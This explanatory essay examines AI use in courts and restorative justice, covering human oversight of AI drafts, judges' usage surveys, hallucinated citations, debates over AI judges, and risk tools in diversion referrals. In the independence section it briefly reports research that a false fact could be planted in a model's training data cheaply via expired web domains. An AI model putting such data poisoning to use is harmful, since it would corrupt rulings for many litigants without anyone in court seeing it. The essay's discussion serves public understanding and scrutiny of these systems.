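# Human Decision-Makers and AI in Legal and Restorative Justice: Who Decides and Who Is Responsible

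## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a legal process?

A legal process keeps a human in the loop when a person must approve, change or reject each recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. Here, a recommendation is any AI output that proposes or strongly shapes a result, such as a risk score, a ranking, a suggested outcome or a draft ruling. Courts, prosecutors, probation services and arbitrators now use AI for parts of their work, from sorting incoming papers to writing first drafts of judgments. Some of the output is clerical, but some can affect who wins a case or how long someone spends in prison.

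The human in the loop is usually the decision-maker, the person the law authorises to decide the case, such as a judge, an arbitrator or a member of a parole board. For England and Wales, Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes a position statement from October 2026 under which judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use in their work, and remain "fully accountable". How much protection such a rule gives depends on the stage of the case at which the output arrives and what the decision-maker has seen by then.

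### Where AI enters a case

Suppose police arrest a man for burglary, and his case passes through courts that use every kind of AI tool now in use or being tested somewhere. Probably no real court uses them all.

His papers arrive first. In Spain, software inside LexNET, the national exchange for court documents, extracts names and other details from each new filing and fills in the fields that route it to the right office. The example comes from the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by CEPEJ, the commission for the efficiency of justice of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. Other tools triage cases, sorting them by priority. The UK Ministry of Justice announced in June 2026, in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, that judges plan to use AI to find cases ready for trial and to group similar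 hearings. If the man is in custody, his place in the queue affects how long he stays there, even though nobody is deciding his guilt at this stage.

AI also seems to be adding to courts' backlogs. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge says that people without lawyers, who once filed one or two motions, can now file ten in twenty minutes. In US federal courts, filings by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, were 62% higher in fiscal year 2025 than in 2019, though it is hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused.

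Next, a judge decides whether to release the man before trial. A risk assessment tool may supply a score estimating how likely the man is to reoffend or miss his court date. In India, however, the Supreme Court's AI Committee published draft regulations in June 2026 that allow AI for transcription, translation and research but forbid using it to assess a person's risk for bail, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*.

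Some of the evidence a judge reads may be a machine's version of what somebody said. Social workers in English family cases use an AI tool to record and transcribe their own notes. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) notes that the original audio is not kept, so a social worker who testifies months later has no recording to check the text against. Judges also use AI to summarise material themselves. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds court filings into an AI tool to get a timeline and sometimes a list of questions for the hearing. Rodriguez said that in an age discrimination suit he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley,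 Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a judge whose colleague used AI to summarise a transcript and got a summary that included a witness who never testified. False material that a generative system presents as real is called a hallucination.

Legal research carries the same risk. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks a tool named Learned Hand which authorities control a point of California law. Products built for lawyers usually link to the cases they cite, which makes checking easier. But Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study that found mistakes in the answers to 17% to 33% of queries to two leading products. Their makers say the products have improved significantly since.

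If the court convicts the man, software can also propose what should happen to him. CEPEJ's examples of decision support include systems that calculate scales for sentencing and compensation. A Bulgarian model, trained on anonymised decisions that judges had selected, both predicts outcomes and drafts judicial acts.

The judge still has to write the ruling, but AI can draft that too. On appeal, the higher court may use the same software, and it works from whatever the earlier stages put into the record. The Michigan Supreme Court uses Learned Hand, according to the company. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, recalled a trial court in Andhra Pradesh that relied on four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. India's Supreme Court later held that deciding a case on nonexistent judgments was misconduct and not merely an error. Chandrachud added that an invented case is easy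 to catch, but a real judgment with an invented paragraph "will pass every casual check."

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Human on the loop is a weaker arrangement than human in the loop, because the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. If the person does nothing, the system's output takes effect, whereas a case with a judge in the loop stays undecided until the judge acts on the draft. Under full automation, the system acts and nobody monitors it.

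These labels apply to individual tasks, so more than one can apply within a single case. The burglary judge may be in the loop for the sentence while software routes the papers by itself and a clerk watches for misdirected ones. When a ministry or a court promises a human in the loop, it is therefore worth asking which task it means.

Human oversight is broader than keeping a human in the loop, and includes all the duties to monitor, understand, override and stop an AI system, whoever performs them. The overseer, the person assigned to watch the system, may be a court official who tracks errors across thousands of cases without deciding any of them. A judge sees a single case closely and has little way of knowing that the same tool made errors in many others.

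### When assisting turns into deciding

Officials tend to accept AI that helps judges prepare a ruling, but not AI that makes one. When the UK government announced AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales, officials called them digital paralegals that would summarise documents and research precedents. Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026) reported the ministry's assurance that AI would play no part in judicial decision-making.

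A judge who relies on a summary cannot weigh what it leaves out. Suppose the summary of a burglary file omits that the only eyewitness first described a different man. The judge could check every sentence, find each one accurate, and still decide the case without knowing about evidence that could change the verdict.

Two judges could approve the same AI-drafted ruling in different ways. One reads the file, reaches a conclusion and then asks for a text setting it out. The other opens the draft first and sees nothing wrong with it. Both comply with a rule that requires human approval, but only the first has a view that the draft could contradict. Rodriguez told Wu that he uses AI to draft rulings only after he has decided, and in areas of law he knows well. Sir Colin Birss, the English judge behind the October statement, described similar conditions when discussing a passage ChatGPT wrote for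 one of his judgments in 2023. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reprints his remarks, including "I'm taking full personal responsibility for what I put in my judgment." These are good conditions for approving a draft, but a signature alone does not show whether they were met, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

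The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, faced a version of this problem with witness statements. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the council distinguishes AI that generates content from AI that influences it, for instance by affecting which facts the writer selects or how they evaluate them. It wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. The society gives the example of an employee who has an AI assistant turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might strengthen the causal language or pick which events to stress, and proofreading the result would not establish whether it had. The proposal does not cover judges, but the reasoning seems to apply to them too, because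 AI can influence a ruling by selecting material for it even when the judge writes every word.

Sometimes the signer is formally in the loop but does not know that AI was involved. Wu reports that filings by two US federal judges in 2025 contained citations to non-existent cases and false quotations, which the judges attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI.

### How much courts use AI now

CEPEJ keeps a public catalogue of what it calls cyberjustice tools, mostly European. As of its June 2026 report, the catalogue listed 176 tools, including 51 added in 2025. Earlier entries were often ordinary digitisation rather than AI, and a significant number of the tools are still pilots. The recent additions lean heavily towards generative AI. Of the 51, CEPEJ classes 33 as decision support and 14 as triage, allocation or workflow automation, with many tools counted in two categories.

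CEPEJ also says it has received no reports of fully automated decision-making without human supervision. This is only partly reassuring, because the catalogue depends largely on what members of CEPEJ's own network submit, and "human supervision" could describe either of the two judges with the identical draft. CEPEJ notes that countries have no systematic way to collect data on how these tools affect justice. It has so far seen no evidence that AI makes decisions fairer or more accurate, only reports that it makes the work faster.

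The best figures for the United States come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a team led by Northwestern University that included Judge Rodriguez. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly. The most widely used were Westlaw's AI research tool (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%).

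| What judges said they use AI for | Share of the 110 who answered |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges, and the survey did not establish what they meant. On the same question, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had just reported using one of the tools. Some of these 15 may use AI so rarely that they don't count it.

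Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, not any difference between the judges who replied and the 390 who did not. Such a difference could bias the figures in either direction. Response rates ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, of whom only six answered. The figures also rely on self-reporting. Judges reported slightly more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and several admitted that they did not know what their staff did. The data are now a year old, so current use is probably higher.

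### Five senses of "responsible"

Rules that keep a person in the loop nearly always add that the person is responsible. The word covers several different relations, and a court can find one of them without the others. In the burglary case:

- Having caused something: a clerk attached another man's criminal record to the file, and the risk score came out high.
- Holding a role: the judge has the duty to decide on bail, whoever prepared the score.
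- Being answerable: the judge must give the man reasons for keeping him in custody, which a higher court can then test.
- Being blameworthy: the judge had time to read the file, did not bother, and signed the order.
- Being liable: the state has to pay the man compensation for unlawful detention.

Most lists of the senses of "responsibility" derive from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four: causal, role, legal liability and moral. In law, answerability should be listed separately, because even a judge who rules carefully and correctly owes the parties an explanation.

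Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. One outcome can therefore have many causes, which may include the clerk's mistake, the score and the judge's haste. On their account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties or liability because no legal system recognises it as a legal person. Nor can it have moral duties or be morally to blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They hold that institutions can have both kinds of duty and can be liable or to blame.

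They also set criteria for assigning someone a role. The duty should be clear, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. These criteria matter for any rule that requires judges to verify everything. One judge in the federal survey, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, thought he or she was unlikely to spot invented citations in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing side pointed them out.

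Liability can differ the most from the other kinds of responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) allows that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for a harm it did nothing to cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. The opposite case is a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions.

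### Restorative justice

Restorative justice depends on consent, whereas a court can impose blame or liability on people who reject it. A 2018 Council of Europe recommendation defines it as any process in which those harmed by crime and those responsible for the harm freely agree to take an active part in resolving what follows from the offence, with the help of a trained and impartial third party, the facilitator. Ordinary sentencing is based on the seriousness of the offence and the aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and, according to the Confederation of European Probation (CEP), tends to neglect the victim's needs. In a restorative process, the participants start from the harm and discuss what needs it created and who has the obligation to meet them. In the burglary case, the man might meet the householder, hear what the break-in did to her, and agree with her on how he will make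 amends.

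## Why should a person have the last word in a legal case?

As long as AI systems make more mistakes than judges, giving a person the last word makes obvious sense. The rule is harder to justify if the systems make fewer. Suppose software drafts the ruling in the burglary case, and its rulings are better on average than those of the judge who has to sign it. Some of the judge's changes will then make the ruling worse, and the defendant will suffer the consequences.

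Many objections to AI judges are about mistakes, such as invented cases, bias learned from old rulings or missed details in the evidence. These objections weaken as the systems improve. A few others would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes, because they concern who may use the state's power and who answers for using it. They seem strong for criminal punishment and much weaker for a dispute over an unpaid invoice that both sides are happy to let a machine decide.

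### The case for AI judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, defended AI judges before any system could do the job. Volokh argues that courts should care about the quality of rulings, however the judge arrives at them, and proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. Volokh would consider the program good enough if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. To test findings of fact, Volokh would use cases in which the organisers know the truth.

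Volokh would promote an AI to judge if it had drafted a court's opinions for years and the judges almost never needed to revise them. He compares this to a law firm that stops checking an associate's every brief once it makes the associate a partner. Volokh argues that keeping a human judge above the AI would let human prejudices back in, such as friendship with one of the lawyers or a wish for re-election. He would start with arbitration, where the parties consent, and accepts that AI judges in US federal courts would generally need a constitutional amendment.

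Persuasiveness is an unreliable measure, though. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, reports almost no correlation between how comprehensive a model's reasoning was and whether the model predicted the court's result (r = 0.08, across 60 outputs scored by people). A comprehensive opinion is not always persuasive, but thoroughness helps persuade readers, and in this study it was little help in identifying wrong predictions.

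Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, covers narrower ground: decisions that officials take in large numbers, with enough past data to make useful predictions. That includes bail, the predictive part of sentencing and welfare claims, but excludes many of the matters that courts now settle by trial. Huq tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision:

- accuracy across the whole population
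- the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons
- the complaint that machines neither reason nor treat people as individuals
- wider social harms, especially shifts in power

Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, and that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a standard that covers due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) states the underlying idea that there is no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless machine errors are harder to fix.

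Huq also says that machines should not make ethical or morally charged judgements. This exception covers a very large share of what a criminal court decides. Software could predict whether the burglar will reoffend, but whether he deserves prison is a moral question. Huq therefore disagrees with defenders of human judges less than it first appears.

Cost and delay weaken the case for requiring a human judge, because a right to one is worth little to people who cannot afford to go to court. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, expects litigants to choose a free or cheap machine decision within minutes over a wait of months or years. According to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), he pointed to eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention.

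### How consistent and accurate are human judges?

Whether a defendant goes home before trial can depend heavily on which judge is on duty. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. For each of 21 magistrates, they built decision trees, which are small models that sort cases by a few facts, such as age and previous warrants. They set aside the roughly 18% of cases that none of a magistrate's good trees could explain. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a simple tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

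Most of the magistrates were fairly predictable, but each decided differently. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The matching relied on court records, so some cases that looked similar on paper may have sounded quite different at the hearing. Manchanda and colleagues do not want to replace the magistrates, and they think people must remain available to correct bad data and deal with unusual circumstances.

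Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a machine would choose better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether one would, using bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. In one simulation, releasing people by predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants. Alternatively, it could cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Manchanda and colleagues note that the algorithm also reduced racial disparities.

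Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Suppose judges jail people who seem drunk or hostile at the hearing, and the records don't show this behavior. These people may be riskier than released defendants with identical records. If so, an algorithm trained only on released defendants will underestimate their risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail, until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare failures to appear using known outcomes, and the algorithm still did better than the stricter judge. But this method cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges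 jailed. The headline figures come from a simulation that had to estimate such outcomes, so they rest on more assumptions.

Even a perfect forecast would leave open how much risk justifies locking up someone whom no court has convicted.

### Experiments with AI as the judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case came in four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy influenced the judges, whereas GPT-4o ignored it and responded strongly to precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges.

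"Silicon Formalism", a follow-up by the same two researchers, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case in which a passenger was hurt in a car accident while a friend was driving. The court had to decide which state's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 scored 100%. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

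How much this favours AI depends on what judges are for. Where the law gives a single answer, a judge who misses it has failed, and GPT-5 did the job better. The war crimes case is harder to score, because sympathy may have led the judges either into error or to something about the defendant that deserved weight. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner took the comparison with students as a warning and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that models learn the official story of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges in practice.

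There is no set of correct sentences to check a model against, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. It reports that every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. This is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, though the study treats it as a sign of accuracy. A system that always proposed something close to the typical sentence would score well even if it ignored whatever made a case unusual. And if judges as a group punish some kinds of people too harshly, the benchmark is also too harsh for those people.

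Consistency can also be a drawback. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people with 26 models on 25 questions about whether conduct was reasonable, a test used in much of the law. The models' answers generally tracked people's, but they varied less and tended to be more favourable to the government and to corporations. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise reports that people disagree with one another far more than models do. It also cites another researcher's data on questions of ordinary meaning, in which three leading models were no closer to the human average than people usually are. The models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from that average, and the typical person's were 21 to 23 points away. If every court uses one model that leans towards corporations, its errors all go in that direction, whereas some of the errors of 21 magistrates with different leanings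 cancel out across the county.

Poor performance is a less durable objection to letting AI decide cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. On average, the models got 72% of the facts right and less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The examiners said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." But models have improved greatly in the year since, so anyone who uses results like these to argue for human judges will have to keep revising the argument.

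### Five arguments for a human judge

Each argument below has two premises and the same conclusion: a person must have the last word.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A court owes people reasons that someone can be made to defend | Only a person can defend reasons as their own |
| Hearing | Parties have a right to a hearing by someone able to understand them | Machines do not understand people |
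| Mercy | A just ruling sometimes has to bend to the individual case | Seeing when to bend takes human judgement |
| Public authority | Only a holder of public office may use the state's force against someone | A machine cannot hold office |
| Independence | Nobody outside the court may steer its rulings | Whoever builds or configures an AI judge can steer it |

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) carries the abstract of an article on whether the duty to give reasons limits how much work courts can hand to AI. The reasons an AI system writes may have little to do with how it reached the result, which Posner counts among the main obstacles to AI judges. Volokh concedes this but says it is equally true of people, who often react first and find their explanation later. His comparison seems right, though limited, and a higher court can test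 a written argument whether a person or an AI produced it.

A judge still adds accountability for the argument behind a decision. Critics can insist that the judge apply the same argument in the next case, and in serious instances the state can discipline or remove the judge. This accountability matters most when a case is so close that the law would allow either result. Even a perfectly accurate machine has no advantage there, because there is no single right answer. Posner wants a human to flip the coin in such cases "so we can argue about it".

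*AI shouldn’t be used to decide even ‘simple’ court cases* (News Arena, 2026) argues that AI cannot recognise suffering, credibility or remorse as a person can. If hearings matter because they help the judge reach the right result, a system that took in everything the burglar said could answer this objection. If they matter because a person facing prison deserves another person's attention, a more accurate system would still not provide it. However, courts often give defendants little of that attention. Harris County, for example, holds tens of thousands of bail hearings a year.

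The public seems to worry mostly that AI judges will make mistakes. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in which ordinary people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. Under some conditions, they rated an AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one. Their preference for humans had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the judge understood the litigant. The participants were imagining a case, and someone whose own liberty is at stake may feel differently. Still, the results fit Vos's prediction that litigants will come to trust machines that prove reliable.

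The Harris County study gives the argument from mercy some support. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the cases that their models could not explain. Some involved form errors or charges in other counties, but others depended on details missing from the data. In one pair, both men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member, but the magistrate released only one because the violence in the other case was much worse. A score based on charges and criminal records would have treated them alike.

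But this is a problem of missing information, and a language model that read the hearing notes might well have noticed the difference. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more broadly that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They also argue that algorithms are not yet ready for the moral and emotional side of judging and may never be. The claim that algorithms are not yet ready is again about error. Volokh answers the claim that they may never be ready by arguing that we want compassionate judgments, which do not require a compassionate judge. The panel can score the opinions for compassion if it cares about that.

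That answer may overlook that a judge who spares the burglar has the power to punish him and chooses not to, while a program that reproduces the pattern of lenient rulings makes no such choice. Some people will find this difference decisive, and others will find it sentimental. Defenders of human mercy should also admit that judges show it unevenly. Volokh's list of human prejudices includes favouring the good-looking, the tall and the charismatic.

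The argument from public authority seems easy to answer, because a legislature could change the law to give an AI system the authority to decide. The argument would then only rule out courts quietly handing over decisions, which Vos also opposes.

The deeper version of the argument is that authority does not come from accuracy at all. Even if a poll could predict every citizen's vote without error, we would still hold the election, because voting is what gives the winner the right to govern. Similarly, a correct sentence might lack authority unless it came from a public official who swore to apply the law and is subject to it. Volokh replies that oaths and offices are valuable only as means to good results. No experiment could settle that disagreement, and it would remain even if the machine were perfect. The argument is much weaker when both parties agree to an AI arbitrator, because the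 authority then comes from their consent, but criminal defendants normally have not given such consent.

**Independence.** Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, warns that private companies are building AI justice as closed products, which their owners could secretly adjust when they dislike the results. Outsiders might also be able to tamper with a model. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, a speaker cited research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. People can also influence decisions without bad intent. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing which model to use is now itself an exercise of legal judgement, and in practice a procurement officer may make that choice.

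One reply is that human judges are "programmed" too, by their education, their background and the databases they search. Górski (2023) argues in *Why a Human Court?* that independence means freedom from undue interference, and that technical safeguards could in theory make an AI judge as independent as a human one. Outside experts can inspect a dataset but not a judge's mind. Volokh adds that testers can give a program the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed.

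These are good points, but the scale of the possible harm weighs against them. Bribing a judge corrupts one courtroom, whereas altering a widely used model can change thousands of rulings overnight without anyone in court seeing it. Even a model that is perfectly accurate today may not be after its next update. The argument therefore still holds as the technology improves, and may grow stronger as more courts depend on the same few systems.

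Having the last word also requires more than signing off on rulings, because a judge is a check on whoever controls the software only if the judge would notice a bad ruling. Vos expects that a judge faced with 1,000 machine decisions would end up approving them under time pressure. In a speech reported by Hilborne (2026) in *Sales*, Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned that judges who stop researching and writing will gradually lose the skills they need to check AI-generated judgments. He suggested that some lawyers, and perhaps judges, may have to do part of their training without AI.

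### Does the right to a fair trial include a human judge?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. It does not specify that the tribunal must be human, perhaps because there was no alternative to human judges in 1950. Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act states that final decisions must remain a human activity.

Górski assesses AI judges against each element of a fair trial. They would probably speed up proceedings, would make no difference to legal aid, and with proper safeguards could be at least as independent as people. Górski's objection is to their fairness. The Strasbourg court, which enforces the Convention, requires judges to examine properly what each party submits. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for instance, it found that the national courts had made no effort to analyse an issue the applicant raised.

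Górski doubts that AI can meet this duty, for three reasons. First, judges must keep up with changing social attitudes, for example when deciding whether harsh criticism went beyond the generally accepted limits of exaggeration. Second, evidence varies from case to case, and its parts can be connected in ways nobody could set out in advance. Third, courts sometimes have to act more boldly because the legislature or the government has stopped working properly, which requires a feel for politics. Górski makes an exception for simple matters such as ordering payment of undisputed invoices.

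Górski's argument is mostly that AI makes errors, and it is limited to AI "in its current state of development", meaning in 2023. Models that generally match people's views of what is reasonable have already weakened the first reason. The third reason would still apply to more capable AI if it meant that only people with a public mandate may check a government, but Górski mainly argues that AI cannot yet do this. The article therefore gives good grounds for caution about the systems of its time, but weaker grounds for a permanent right to a human judge.

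Lord Sales sees two ways AI might decide cases under Article 6. Parties can already waive some of their fair-trial rights if the waiver is voluntary and properly informed, so they might agree to have AI settle a certain class of dispute. AI might also decide cases at first instance, subject to review by a human court. The Strasbourg court already accepts this structure for specialist administrative bodies, and Sales mentions regulatory, planning and welfare cases as candidates. He considers serious criminal proceedings "a very different matter". Vos calls the right to a human judicial decision "deeply entrenched" and thinks courts may be unable to impose a machine's judgment on an unwilling party.

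Both proposals would let people take a challenge to a human, but an AI decision that nobody challenged would take effect without a human in the loop. The remaining protection would depend on how easily people could bring a challenge. A welfare claimant who has lost her income and has no lawyer may never reach the human court.

The essay in News Arena objects to starting with simple cases. Somebody has to decide which cases are simple, and a benefits dispute that looks routine on paper may decide whether a family can pay its rent. The essay predicts a two-tier system in which some people get a judge and others get a machine. Existing schemes don't go that far. Human clerks oversee Estonia's semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €7,000, and judges in Frankfurt used a trial system to assemble the text of air passenger rulings after making their decisions.

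Consent has a similar weakness. If a machine's decision takes minutes and a judge's takes two years, a litigant who needs the money will choose the machine, even if she would much rather have a person. The state would have to keep the human court reasonably quick and affordable for her choice to be free, and AI judges are supposed to save that expense. Farooqui would make a human judge an explicit procedural right, and examines how states could create one through treaty interpretation, constitutional provisions or model legislation.

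## Why does restorative justice depend on people, and where can AI assist?

A court has the authority to decide what happens to the burglar, but nobody in a restorative process does. The facilitator cannot order him to pay for the broken window or the householder to accept his apology. According to the Council of Europe's *Commentary to Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)8* (2018), an agreement is allowed only if the parties accept it voluntarily.

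The main argument for AI judges, that they might rule more accurately, therefore doesn't apply to restorative justice, because an agreement has no correct answer apart from what the participants accept. If software predicted exactly what the burglar and the householder would agree to, they could have the terms without meeting, but she would not have asked him why he picked her house, and he would not have had to answer. For some participants that exchange is enough by itself, particularly if one apologises and the other accepts.

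Participants in restorative justice are harder to replace with AI than the facilitator is. In a burglary case, replacing the burglar or the householder would end the process, but the facilitator is there to help them, and software might do some of that work. The standards are clearly written for human facilitators. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)8* (2018) calls for facilitators from all sections of society, with training, sound judgement and interpersonal skills. It does not bind governments and contains no rule on AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a separate recommendation on AI in prisons and probation services, where some facilitators work.

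### Referral

A judge, prosecutor or police officer can refer a case to a restorative justice service, or the participants can ask for it themselves. A referral only means that a facilitator contacts the participants to explain the option. Officials who are unsure whether someone's age or mental capacity rules it out should ask the service first. Many cases never reach a service because the officials handling them don't know about restorative justice or don't support it, and in many countries they have no duty to mention it.

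AI could search police files for cases with an identifiable victim and a suspect who accepts responsibility, and remind the officer to make a referral. Wrongly flagging a case would mostly waste a facilitator's time, though an unwelcome approach can distress a victim. The danger is greater if software ranks people by suitability and those ranked lowest are never told that the option exists.

The closest real example comes from Durham, in north-east England, where police used a machine-learning model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to class people they arrested as high, medium or low risk of committing a crime in future. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled* reports that police assessed more than 12,000 people with it between 2016 and 2021. Durham used risk forecasts to recruit moderate-risk arrestees for a trial of Checkpoint, a voluntary diversion programme in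 which people sign a four-month contract instead of facing prosecution. Checkpoint need not involve meeting a victim, but it shows how a risk score can control access to an alternative to prosecution.

Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that, in a two-year pilot, HART was only marginally more accurate than police custody sergeants at forecasting reoffending by people brought into custody. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, objects that HART used racist data profiles and deliberately overestimated risk. When police use the score to decide who is offered help, overestimating risk shuts out people who would have done well, though it might make sense if the aim is to avoid releasing someone dangerous.

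The trial of Checkpoint also does not settle whether HART was a good way to choose people. Weir, Kilili and colleagues (2022), in *Checkpoint*, evaluated the programme itself, and a trial of moderate-risk people cannot show how people in the other risk bands would have done. After a referral, Checkpoint's caseworkers, known as navigators, assess each participant one to one, according to Durham PCC's *PCC toasts 10th anniversary of pioneering crime diversion scheme Checkpoint*.

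### Preparation and consent

The facilitator next meets the burglar and the householder separately. *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities* (Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi, 2023) calls this a pre-conference. The facilitator explains the process and asks each of them the questions they will face at the meeting: what happened, who it affected and how, and what would repair the harm. The meeting goes ahead only if both want it and the facilitator thinks it can happen without causing more harm.

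The facilitator must also tell participants their rights, how to complain, and the possible consequences of taking part, including any effect on the criminal case. Nobody may pressure them into joining, and they can withdraw at any time. The facilitator must make sure they understand all this before they consent.

For *Mitigating risk in restorative justice*, Shapland, Buchan and colleagues interviewed 30 experienced practitioners from 11 European jurisdictions to learn how facilitators judge whether a meeting is safe. Half had handled at least one homicide case, and 20 had handled sexual assaults. Nine used some kind of checklist or form, but none used an actuarial tool, which calculates a person's risk from statistics about similar people.

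HART forecasts whether the burglar will commit another crime, whereas the facilitator wants to know whether this particular meeting could hurt someone and what would make it safer. A burglar with a long record may be a good participant, while a first-time offender who denies the break-in is not. The facilitators told Shapland and colleagues that they rarely had to stop a case. When they did, it was usually because the offender denied responsibility, someone was making threats, or illness or drugs made communication impossible at the time; the type of offence mattered much less.

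Much of what facilitators learned came out only in conversation. A criminal record would not show, for example, that one shoplifter laughs when he is nervous. He warned the facilitator about this and asked that the victim be told beforehand so that she would not think he was mocking her. In Belgium, a therapist thought a victim was not ready, but the victim answered, "I think I will never be ready but I have to do this." The facilitator took the therapist's advice seriously, discussed it with the victim and went ahead.

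These interviews are good evidence of what experienced facilitators do, but weaker evidence that it works. The researchers found the facilitators through their own contacts, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the risks were real or whether the facilitators' methods are the best ways to assess them. They also know of no tool that anyone has checked against what later happened in restorative meetings. A good statistical tool might pick up dangers that facilitators miss, especially in domestic abuse, where one facilitator admitted, "I know there are things that I don't see." But it would replace only part of the facilitator's conversation with participants, which also prepares them and lets them say what they fear.

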